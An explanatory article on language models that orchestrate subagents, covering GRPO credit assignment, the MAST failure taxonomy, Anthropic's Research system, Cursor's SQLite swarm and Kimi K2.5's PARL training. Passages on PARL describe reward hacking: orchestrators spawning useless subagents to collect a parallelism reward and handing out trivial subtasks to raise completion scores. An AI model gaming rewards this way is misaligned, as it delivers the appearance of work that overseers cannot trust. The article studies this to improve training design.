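# Language models trained to split tasks and direct their own subagents

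## What it means for a model to direct its own subagents

Some AI systems use several language models for one task. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, writes instructions for the others and combines their results. A subagent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one piece of the work. In early systems, people decided in advance how to divide the work, often as a fixed sequence of roles such as planner, coder and critic. Since 2025, some developers have instead trained models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to decide this themselves.

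Suppose a user provides a list of 60 companies and asks for the founding year of each. Somebody or something has to decide whether one agent should work through the list or several should share it, what to tell each agent, and what to do when two of them return different years for the same company.

### Agents, contexts and scaffolds

A language model on its own only reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more of them. Engineers turn it into an agent by letting it call tools and feeding the results back to it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models autonomously using tools in a loop. In the company list example, the model writes a search query, a program runs the search and pastes the results below the query, and the model reads them and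 writes another query. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead.

That program is part of the scaffold, the ordinary code and prompts around a model that give it tools, memory, a role and a turn to act. Some authors call this the "harness". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey with a cutoff of May 2026, treats the harness as a fixed layer on both sides of the model that determines what text the model sees and which actions its output can trigger. So a model can start a subagent only if someone has written a tool for starting one. Zhang adds that fine-tuning a model through a different harness produces, in practice, a different policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the trained model seen as a rule that maps what an agent has read so far to what it does next.

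An agent's context is what it has read so far, and its context window is the most that context can hold. Problems start well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, reports that models recall material less accurately as the context grows. It attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, giving n² pairs for n tokens. If the web pages for one company come to 9,000 tokens, the pages for sixty companies come to 540,000. Anthropic's research system cut off the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, a limit that a single agent working through the companies in order would reach at about the twenty-third.

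A subagent avoids this because it has its own context. The orchestrator calls the spawning tool with an instruction such as "find the founding years of these ten companies and return name, year and source". The scaffold opens a new context, adds the instruction and runs the loop there. The subagent may read 90,000 tokens of web pages, but only its ten lines of results enter the orchestrator's context. Anthropic describes similar proportions in real systems, where a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. But if a subagent mistakes the year of a merger for the year of founding, the page that would reveal the mistake stays in the subagent's context, and the orchestrator receives only a plausible number.

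Several agents can share one policy. For example, six subagents can be six runs of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), differing only in what each has read. Subagents can also run on different weights from the orchestrator. Anthropic reported results for a system in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A swarm is many agents working on one task at once, whether or not they share weights or have an orchestrator, although some authors use the word only for systems with an orchestrator.

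### Training on the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration of how much a model can learn from outcome rewards. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It rewarded correct final answers and gave equal weight to a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers, but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it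 began to check its work and explore alternatives. This method is appealing for orchestration because, if it also works for delegation, nobody needs to know beforehand how to split a task well.

The algorithm behind R1-Zero is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward means little without a yardstick, since a score of 1 is unremarkable on an easy problem and impressive on a hard one. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average score of the group serves as the yardstick. Each attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ then receives an "advantage":

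$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The simplest possible reward, as defined in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if a verifier finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every score here is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are then +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the other two. To keep the change small, training clips how much credit a single update can give for changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy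 of itself.

If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group provides no training signal for the task. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Groups are larger in practice, with 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. These sizes are practical when an attempt is one model writing one solution. When an attempt is a whole run with dozens of agents, as Zhang points out, even a group of eight multiplies an already large amount of compute by eight.

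The same arithmetic applies when the attempt is an orchestrated run, because the orchestrator starts a subagent by writing text, a tool call a few dozen tokens long. In four hypothetical runs on the 60 companies, the reward is 1 only if all 60 years are right. In run one, the orchestrator starts six subagents and the table is correct. In run two, it starts none and loses track of its early findings. In run three, it splits the list as sensibly as in run one but swaps two rows when merging the results. In run four, it starts six useful subagents and a seventh that repeats finished work, and the table is correct. The scores are again 1, 0, 0, 1. Under an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so the update makes the redundant seventh subagent more probable, along with everything else in run four. It also makes the good split in run three less probable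 because of the bad merge.

This is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out during training which decisions deserve the reward or the blame. Averaging over many groups helps, since good splits should turn up more often in winning runs than in losing ones, but it is less clear how much it helps in long runs. Zhang argues informally, without a proof or an estimate of how quickly the problem grows, that when one final score covers more decisions, the contribution of each becomes harder to tell from noise. In Zhang's example, one critical message turns a run of 1,500 steps from failure into success but receives the same weight as routine messages. The obvious remedy is to score the steps as well as the result. *DeepSeekMath* tried this for mathematics, using a separate reward model to score each step, and the idea is related to an older hope that people can check small steps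 more easily than whole answers. But Zhang notes that every added signal also gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, an orchestrator that earns reward for working in parallel can start subagents that do nothing useful.

### The five decisions of orchestration

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to spawn a subagent, which agent to delegate to, how to communicate, how to aggregate the results, and when to stop. Who makes these decisions depends on the system's design.

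In a fixed workflow, people define the roles and the order of work. Anthropic made the same distinction in a December 2024 post, which separated workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which models direct their own process and tool use. For the company list, a programmer might write a loop that cuts the list into six blocks of ten, sends each block out with the same template and joins the six resulting tables. The models do all the reading, but the programmer has made all five decisions before the user types anything.

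A prompted orchestrator chooses the split itself, guided by written instructions. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), the key difference from a fixed workflow is that the set of subagents does not exist before the run starts. At each step, the orchestrator observes the state of the work and outputs an action. If the action is to spawn a subagent, it also specifies that agent's configuration. The prompts in Anthropic's research system advised using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 subagents for direct comparisons and more than ten for complex research. Finding sixty founding years fits none of these categories neatly, because it involves sixty simple facts, so the orchestrator has to judge how to split the task. Anthropic describes a similar real task, which was to list every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. Its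 system divided the task among subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searching one item after another did not.

A trained orchestrator looks the same from outside as it reads the list, calls the spawning tool and writes instructions. The difference is that training has updated its weights according to how well its earlier splitting and delegating worked. It may therefore tend to start six subagents rather than sixty even though no prompt or code specifies this.

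| Decision | Fixed workflow | Prompted orchestrator | Trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to spawn | The programmer: always six agents | The orchestrator, within written advice on numbers | The orchestrator, by habits that earlier scores strengthened |
| Whom to delegate to | The programmer: ten names each, in list order | The orchestrator, choosing among agents that the prompt describes | The orchestrator, leaning towards choices that came up in winning runs |
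| How to communicate | The programmer: one template for all | The orchestrator, following advice on what an instruction should contain | The orchestrator, in wording that past rewards made more probable |
| How to aggregate | The programmer: code joins six tables | The orchestrator, with any written rules for conflicting years | The orchestrator, by whatever way of merging tended to score well |
| When to stop | The programmer: after the sixth table | The orchestrator judges whether gaps remain, up to any limit in the code | Often a limit in the code or an outside signal, otherwise the orchestrator |

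The last row differs from the others because none of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to 4 May 2026 explicitly trains the decision to stop. An outcome reward probably still shapes that decision as a side effect, since the tokens that end a run receive the same advantage as the rest. Training the decision to spawn a subagent is difficult because, as Zhang argues, finished runs alone cannot show what would have happened from the same point without the subagent.

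It is also hard to tell from public information whether a model was trained to direct subagents or only prompted to. Zhang treats Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest documented case of a trained orchestrator. Public material shows that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run agents in parallel, but not whether training targeted the agents' coordination. "Prompted" can therefore mean only that a system is not known to have been trained for this.

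### Where the plan is made, and what caused the result

Two questions apply to every system of this kind. The first is where planning authority sits, meaning the power to decide what the subtasks are, who does them and when the work is finished. It can sit in code that people wrote, as in the loop over six blocks. It can sit in one running agent, whose context then holds as much of the plan as the agent wrote down, and stopping that agent stops the planning. Or it can sit in one set of weights that many agents share. For example, each of the six subagents might be able to start its own helpers, or six agents with no orchestrator might divide the list by messaging each other. No single context then holds the whole plan, but if all the agents run on the same weights, one policy makes every planning decision, and a bad habit in that policy can show up in all of them at once. Systems often mix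 these arrangements, as when the orchestrator chooses the split but code caps the number of subagents.

The other question is whether an outcome can be traced to its cause. Say the finished table gives a wrong year for one company. The trace, which is the recorded sequence of spawning, instructions, tool calls, messages and returned results, may show the step at which the wrong year first appeared. Finding that step, and the agent that took it, is failure attribution. It happens after a run, whereas credit assignment happens during training. But the step leaves open which component was at fault:

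- the instruction, if it said "when the company began" and left open whether a predecessor firm counts;
- the subagent, if it misread a clear page;
- the merging of results, if the orchestrator had two years in front of it and kept the wrong one;
- the scaffold, if it cut the page off above the relevant line;
- the training, if earlier rewards had favoured accepting the first year that a search turns up.

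Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so changing one component and rerunning the task once tells us little about that component's effect. It is also hard to tell what produced a correct table. Six agents may succeed because the orchestrator divided the work well, or only because six agents make more attempts than one. The usual check is to compare the swarm of N agents with best-of-N, which runs N independent attempts without coordination and counts a success if any of them succeeds.

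## Roles written by people, and orchestrators steered by prompts

*ChatDev* (2023) and *MetaGPT* (2023) both use a fixed workflow that imitates a software company, with language-model agents as its staff. In *ChatDev*, work moves through design, coding and testing, and the agents reach a result in each phase by talking to each other over several turns. *MetaGPT* bases its workflow on standard operating procedures, the written routines that a company keeps for recurring work. Its agents post to a shared message pool and subscribe to the messages relevant to their roles.

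Suppose a user asks ChatDev for a chess program. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a paper that extends ChatDev, lists seven roles that the scaffold can assign: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. In the design phase, the scaffold tells one agent that it is the chief executive and another that it is the chief technology officer, and the two work out the design together. In the coding phase, the programmer writes the code based on their decisions. An agent that lacks a detail can ask for it before answering, a feature ChatDev's developers added to reduce invented code. A reviewer comments on the program, and the tester compiles it in a prepared environment and judges whether it works.

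In ChatDev, the models write everything that passes between the roles, but the people who built the system chose who speaks to whom, and in what order, before anyone asked for a chess program. If the two executive roles never mention castling, no later role has the job of raising it, and the program may compile without errors but not allow castling.

### Why the early systems failed

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. On a set of programming tasks, ChatDev succeeded 33.3% of the time and MetaGPT 40%. The tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are several generations old, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest, though the kinds of failure the study found remain more relevant.

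In the April 2025 version of the study, six annotators worked with about 200 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They did not start from a list of expected errors. They read traces, named what went wrong, compared the names and merged them until new traces stopped producing new kinds. This gave 14 failure modes, which the resulting taxonomy, MAST, sorts into three categories:

- specification issues, 41.8% of the failures found, such as violating the task's requirements, repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop;
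- misalignment between agents, 36.9%, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information or acting against one's own stated reasoning;
- task verification, 21.3%, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly or not at all.

These percentages measure how often each kind of failure appeared, not how often it caused a run to fail, since one trace can contain several failures and the agents can recover from some of them. The most common failure was repeating steps, at about 17%. Disobeying an assigned role accounted for only 0.5%, so agents mostly kept to their written roles, and much of the trouble arose in matters the roles did not cover.

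Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come more from how the agents are organised than from the limits of each model. They compare this to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are skilled. To test the idea, they rewrote role descriptions and changed the architecture of some systems. ChatDev improved by up to 15.6%, which shows that design matters, but it remained unreliable. They conjecture that better models will not be enough to remove these failures.

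Annotators in the study also found it hard to agree on what kind of failure had occurred, even with the complete trace. When three annotators first labelled the same five traces, their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.88 only after three rounds of rewriting the definitions. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), lets a failure carry several labels because several causes can interact in the same run.

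### Anthropic's Research feature

A fixed sequence of roles suits work whose steps people can foresee. Anthropic argued in June 2025 that people cannot foresee the steps of research, because what an agent finds changes what it should look for next. Its Research feature therefore uses a prompted orchestrator, the lead agent, which saves its plan to a memory outside its context and decides after each round of parallel searches whether to start more subagents. People still fixed part of the order. The lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continues, and a separate citation agent always goes through the finished report to match claims to sources.

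On an internal test that Anthropic designed, ran and graded, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. A good part of the 90.2% gain therefore plausibly came from using more tokens, and only a comparison at equal token use could show how much came from splitting the task well.

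The first versions delegated badly. Some agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, some searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and some distracted each other with constant updates. The lead agent's instructions were also too short. When it told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

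Anthropic's main remedy was to write better prompts. The lead agent is now prompted to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. Anthropic added the team-size rules described in the first section because agents were putting too much effort into easy questions. It also told agents to start with short, broad searches and narrow them later, because they tended to write long queries that returned little. Human testers noticed that agents chose pages tuned for search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, which the automatic grading had missed. Adding advice on judging sources to the prompts helped reduce this problem.

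Steering an orchestrator with prompts is fast because it requires no retraining. Anthropic began with about 20 test queries and says that a small change of wording could raise a success rate from 30% to 80%. But the model may not follow a prompt, and the people who write it can only check how often it does. Anthropic adds that small changes to the lead agent can change how subagents behave unpredictably. Developers who train the orchestrator, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, try to replace some of these instructions with rewards for delegating well.

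### Cursor's swarm rebuilds SQLite

In the same post, Anthropic warned that most coding offered fewer truly parallel tasks than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has since tried to run hundreds of coding agents on one project. Its experience suggests that the warning was sound, though perhaps too pessimistic about how much better design could help.

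In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status, and each locked a task in a shared file before working on it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. This version built a web browser of about a million lines in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described such systems as buggy, incomplete and expensive, and Cursor later said that the browser fell far short of polished software.

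In July 2026, Cursor compared that swarm with a redesigned one by having them rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor's own account, the agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, no tests, no working copy of SQLite and no internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents that these tests existed.

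The new swarm keeps the two roles but separates them strictly. Planners split a goal into pieces and delegate them but never write code, while each worker receives one piece and never plans. Lin separates the roles because each agent has limited context, and a single agent on a long job has to hold both the overall goal and the current detail, and tends to lose one. Lin suspects that separating these contexts matters more than running agents in parallel. The planners decide how far the tree of tasks branches, so the swarm has no fixed size or shape.

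With hundreds of agents, the swarm failed in ways that human teams rarely do. Cursor addressed each failure with a different mix of prompts, code and extra agents.

| Failure | What happened | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Two planners, unaware of each other, built the same thing in different ways | Prompts tell planners to make design decisions themselves and never to give one question to two branches |
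| Contention | Two planners knew of each other and kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, the compiler checks the code's links to them, and a reconciler merges contradictions |
| Merge conflicts | Workers changed the same file, then overwrote the other's work or gave up their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Megafiles | Many small additions made popular files huge | Workers flag the file, the system blocks new changes to it, and another agent splits it |
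| Ossification | Agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing | Agents may break core code if they leave a comment explaining why |

Lin attributes the last failure to a habit the models learned from working alongside people in existing codebases, where leaving the core alone is usually wise. So even though people wrote the roles in this system, training had already shaped how agents chose their work, and Cursor had to write a rule against that habit.

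Cursor ran the old and new swarms with the same models and time budget, in four combinations of planner and worker models. After four hours, the new runs passed between 73% and 85% of the test suite and the old runs between 11% and 77%. Every new run later reached 100%. The difference was clearest with Grok 4.5 in both roles. In about two hours, the old swarm made 68,000 code changes, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace, and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. In that run, 1,173 agents touched a single file and collided on it 7,771 times. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. The old swarm also divided the code into 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, while the new one settled on nine.

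The new swarm also wrote much shorter code. When Fable 5 planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, did the work, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's engine was 64,305 lines long and the new swarm's was 9,908.

Costs varied far more than scores. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the totals from Cursor's chart:

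| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 alone for $5,153 and Fable 5 alone for $20,057, but graded those runs only informally.

Planning cost about the same in the cheapest and most expensive of the four graded runs, $928 with Opus 4.8 and $1,192 with GPT-5.5, but the workers cost $411 in the first and $9,373 in the second. The price per token and the number of tokens both seem to have mattered. The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to the price of the models, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the run planned by Opus 4.8 only 2.6 billion. Because the runs used different planners and different workers, we can't tell which model was responsible for the extra tokens.

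The two runs with Composer 2.5 workers are easier to compare because only the planner changed. Fable 5 spent slightly less on planning than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens. The most likely explanation is that its plans left the workers with more to do, though Lin doesn't report repeated runs that could rule out chance.

Cursor was testing its own product, on a task that favored it. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that SQLite has a complete and stable specification, whereas most product teams are still working out what to build, and that a database can pass the test suite without being ready for production. The code that Cursor published, which comes from the run with Opus 4.8 alone, lacks SQLite's C interface and the locks that let several programs use a database safely at once. SQLite's source code is also public, so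 the models had very probably seen it in training, and withholding it from the agents would not have removed what they remembered. These advantages don't undermine the comparison between the old and new swarms, since both had them, but they limit what we can infer about other projects from the 100% result.

### Structure in code, for and against

Other systems of 2026 fix part of the structure so that the orchestrator cannot change it. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research system whose orchestrator splits the question but cannot decide alone when to answer it. The tool for submitting a final report stays unavailable until an agent that worked on the question and a dedicated reviewer have both verified the proposed answer, and a task exists to look for an alternative answer. The check is "a branch in the harness, not an instruction in a prompt", although it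 becomes advisory after a time limit (300 seconds by default) so that the run can end. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a preview feature in its Antigravity coding tool, describes a related arrangement in which named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work.

A rule in code is easy to remove, which makes its effect easy to measure. Yoon and colleagues did this with ArcticSwarm, and few claims about why a multi-agent system works have evidence as direct as theirs. The system answered 82.6% of 830 research questions correctly with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B. Removing all the review steps lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Removing only a rule that keeps some searchers from reading their teammates' findings lowered it by 3.8 points, and the share of runs in which teams held on to a wrong first answer rose from 22.3% to 32.2%.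 The researchers had looked at the first 100 questions while designing the final check, but the losses were the same on the other 730.

Written structure may also let people predict failures before a run. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific arrangements of agents to specific failures from MAST. In a sequential pipeline, later agents turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability without checking it. Where agents criticised each other's views, pressure to agree could suppress a minority that was right. The paper considers it feasible to predict such failures from a system's specification alone, but its evidence is a small experiment with a few case studies. If the result holds up, it is a strong reason to keep roles in a form that people can read, because a trained orchestrator's learned behaviour has no such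 specification.

The argument against roles written by people is that they depend on a guess about how the work will go, and the guess can be wrong. In January, Cursor removed an integrator role that controlled quality and resolved conflicts, because the role created more bottlenecks than it solved and workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, Cursor had found that workers handled conflicts badly, and added a neutral agent to resolve them. Both decisions may have been right for the swarm at the time, but people had to discover each one by watching runs go wrong. ChatDev would have used the same roles for a calculator as for a chess program, including a chief executive, even though a calculator has little need for one.

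Duplicated effort is also evidence against human design, though weaker evidence. It is the most common failure in MAST, and it also appeared among Anthropic's subagents and Cursor's planners. Anthropic and Cursor both reduced it by writing clearer rules, so duplication is at least as much a reason to improve the rules as to replace them. Training might produce rules that nobody had thought to write, or rules specific to one task.

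### Who plans here, and what people can trace

In ChatDev and MetaGPT, code and role descriptions determine almost all of the planning. In Anthropic's Research feature, one lead agent plans during the run, within limits that people wrote and can quickly change. Cursor's swarm is harder to classify because people fixed the two roles, but many planners choose the subtasks, each in its own context and all using the same model within a run. The three SQL packages in the old run show that planners with identical weights can still make incompatible plans. Cursor had to supply shared documents before its planners could coordinate.

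The cause of a result is easiest to find when people can change one written rule and rerun the system on many tasks, as Yoon and colleagues did. Cursor changed its prompts, version control, review and conflict handling together, so its comparison measures only the effect of the new scaffold as a whole. Lin suspects that the stacked reviews, in which several reviewers each see different parts of the work, did much to keep quality up, but the experiment did not test them separately.

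To explain a single failed run, developers need its trace more than the system's design. When users complained that Research missed obvious information, Anthropic could not tell whether the agents had written bad queries, chosen poor sources or used a broken tool until it added full tracing in production. Sometimes the fault lay in a tool's description, which no agent in the run had written. Anthropic had an agent test a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. Researchers working with recorded runs have found that identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure is difficult even with a full trace.

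Readable prompts do not make behaviour predictable either. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison, but it went into runaway spirals under the prompts that worked for the other models. Lin thinks it gave more weight to literal and emphatic wording than the other models did. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts and used GPT-5.5 instead. Reading the prompts beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in how one particular model responded to them.

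## Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI tried to change a model's habits through training, rather than work around them with better prompts. In January 2026 it released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and a mode called Agent Swarm in which the model creates subagents and gives them work. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the idea dates from June 2025, when an employee was setting up Kimi to collect stock-market information every day. At the hundredth line of if-else rules, she realised that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand, which raised the question of why the model could not design one itself.

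Moonshot calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The fullest account of it is the model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). PARL trains only the orchestrator, although the subagents also carry out tasks in every training run.

### Two tools for delegating

The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code. It also has two tools for delegation. The first, `create_subagent`, defines a subagent by its name and system prompt, which is the standing instruction at the top of an agent's context. The second, `assign_task`, launches a subagent defined this way and gives it a task. Several subagents can run at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

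For the list of 60 companies, the orchestrator could write one configuration for a "founding-year researcher", including advice on which sources to trust, and launch it twelve times with five names each. The orchestrator writes the roles itself and varies them from task to task, whereas in ChatDev people wrote the sentence telling an agent that it was the chief executive. A diagram in Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, shows an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker.

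The orchestrator can also ignore both tools and do all the research itself. Cursor ruled this out for its planners by forbidding them to write code. Moonshot left the choice open, so training had to teach the model when delegating was worthwhile.

In its tests, Moonshot still instructed the orchestrator, through the description of `assign_task`, to launch agents concurrently whenever possible, and through the system prompt, to work as efficiently as it could. The results therefore reflect both the training and a mild prompt to work in parallel.

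### Why the subagents stay frozen

Moonshot runs the subagents on an earlier checkpoint of the model (a saved copy of its weights), chosen before the training run starts. The orchestrator runs on the weights being trained. It reads the list of companies and writes its tool calls. The subagents search and reply, and the scaffold pastes their replies into the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator then writes the table and receives a score.

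The update that follows changes the probability of the orchestrator's own tokens, but not of the tokens the subagents wrote. The algorithm treats a subagent's reply as input to the orchestrator, like a page from a search engine.

Moonshot gives two reasons in *Kimi K2.5* for training only the orchestrator. The first is credit assignment. If the final table is wrong, the score does not show whether the orchestrator divided the list badly or a subagent misread a page, and updating both would penalize whichever had done well. The second is stability. Learning to instruct subagents is harder if they change at the same time, because an instruction that worked earlier in training may no longer work. Other developers update the orchestrator and subagents together, and have had to handle these problems in other ways.

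Freezing the subagents solves only part of the credit problem. The orchestrator both splits the work and merges the results, so training can still penalize a good split because of a bad merge, as with the swapped rows in the first section. And if a frozen subagent misreads a clear page, training makes the orchestrator less likely to repeat an instruction that was good. The hope is that such errors average out over many runs, which should happen more easily when the subagents' error rate stays constant.

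The underlying algorithm resembles GRPO, but Moonshot does not divide by the standard deviation, which avoids GRPO's bias towards very easy and very hard tasks. Moonshot also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it, which it considers essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

Training the orchestrator takes a lot of computing. Moonshot built software that manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, and saved computing by starting with small subagents and moving to larger ones later. This order could affect what the orchestrator learns, although Moonshot reports no experiment on it. Weak subagents may need short assignments and frequent checks, and an orchestrator trained with them would have to unlearn some of this caution once its subagents improve.

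### A reward for delegating, and its side effect

With only an outcome reward, the orchestrator tended to stop delegating and work alone, even though it could run agents in parallel. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the strategy make it worse even though a very different strategy would be better.

A model could get stuck working alone. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly at first, with vague instructions and overlapping assignments, so its runs with subagents score lower than its runs without them. Each update then makes delegation rarer. Eventually every attempt in a group is solo, and the model can't learn about delegation by comparing them.

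PARL therefore adds two temporary rewards to the score for the result:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 \cdot r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \cdot r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the orchestrator solved the task. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards it for creating subagents, which keeps delegation common enough for the model to get better at it. But the model can also collect this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.

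Moonshot does not publish the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ or the exact formulas for the two extra rewards, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, both weights start at 0.3, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is 1 for any run with at least ten subagents and 0 otherwise, and the result counts only if the whole table is right.

| Run on the 60 companies | Subtasks finished | Score early in training | Score at the end |
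|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve subagents, correct table | All | 1.6 | 1 |
| No subagents, correct table | None assigned | 1.0 | 1 |
| Twelve subagents, rows swapped in the merge | All | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forty subagents with muddled tasks, wrong table | A quarter | 0.375 | 0 |
| No subagents, wrong table | None assigned | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, when most tables are wrong, the last three runs might form a group. An outcome reward would score all three zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. With the extra rewards, the sensible split scores best and the solo run worst. Without $r_{\text{finish}}$, the sensible split and the muddled one would both score 0.3.

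The completion reward is still a weak test of whether the work was useful. Twelve subagents can all finish their subtasks even if they all look up the same company. An orchestrator could also raise its completion rate by handing out trivial subtasks and keeping the difficult work.

The first two rows show why the extra rewards must be temporary. Both runs produce a correct table, but the run with subagents scores 1.6 and the solo run only 1.0. If the extra rewards stayed, the model would learn to start twelve agents for a question that one search could answer. Moonshot therefore lowers both weights to zero during training, so that the finished model is optimised only for the result. In the launch post, Moonshot describes this as encouraging parallelism early and gradually shifting the focus to task success.

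### Critical steps

Once the extra rewards are gone, a solo run and a swarm run with equally good results receive the same score. Moonshot still encourages parallel work by limiting time, which it measures in critical steps. The idea comes from project planning, where the longest chain of dependent jobs determines how soon a project can finish.

A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that work at the same time. The length of a stage is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, plus the number taken by the slowest subagent:

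$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of critical steps in a run of $T$ stages, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes in that stage. Suppose each of the 60 companies takes five steps to research. One agent working through the list needs 60 × 5 = 300 steps. If the orchestrator instead uses one step to launch twelve subagents with five companies each, each subagent works for 25 steps, and the orchestrator merges the results in one more step, the run has 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 critical steps.

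An uneven split loses most of this advantage. If one subagent receives twenty companies and the other eleven share the remaining forty, the total is 1 + 100 + 1 = 102. The orchestrator has to wait for the subagent with twenty companies after the others finish, so adding more subagents to share the other forty would not lower the total.

With a limit of, say, 100 critical steps, the even split finishes easily, the uneven split narrowly fails to finish, and the solo agent has researched only twenty companies when it runs out of steps. The outcome reward then favours the even split, even though no part of the reward measures balance or parallel work.

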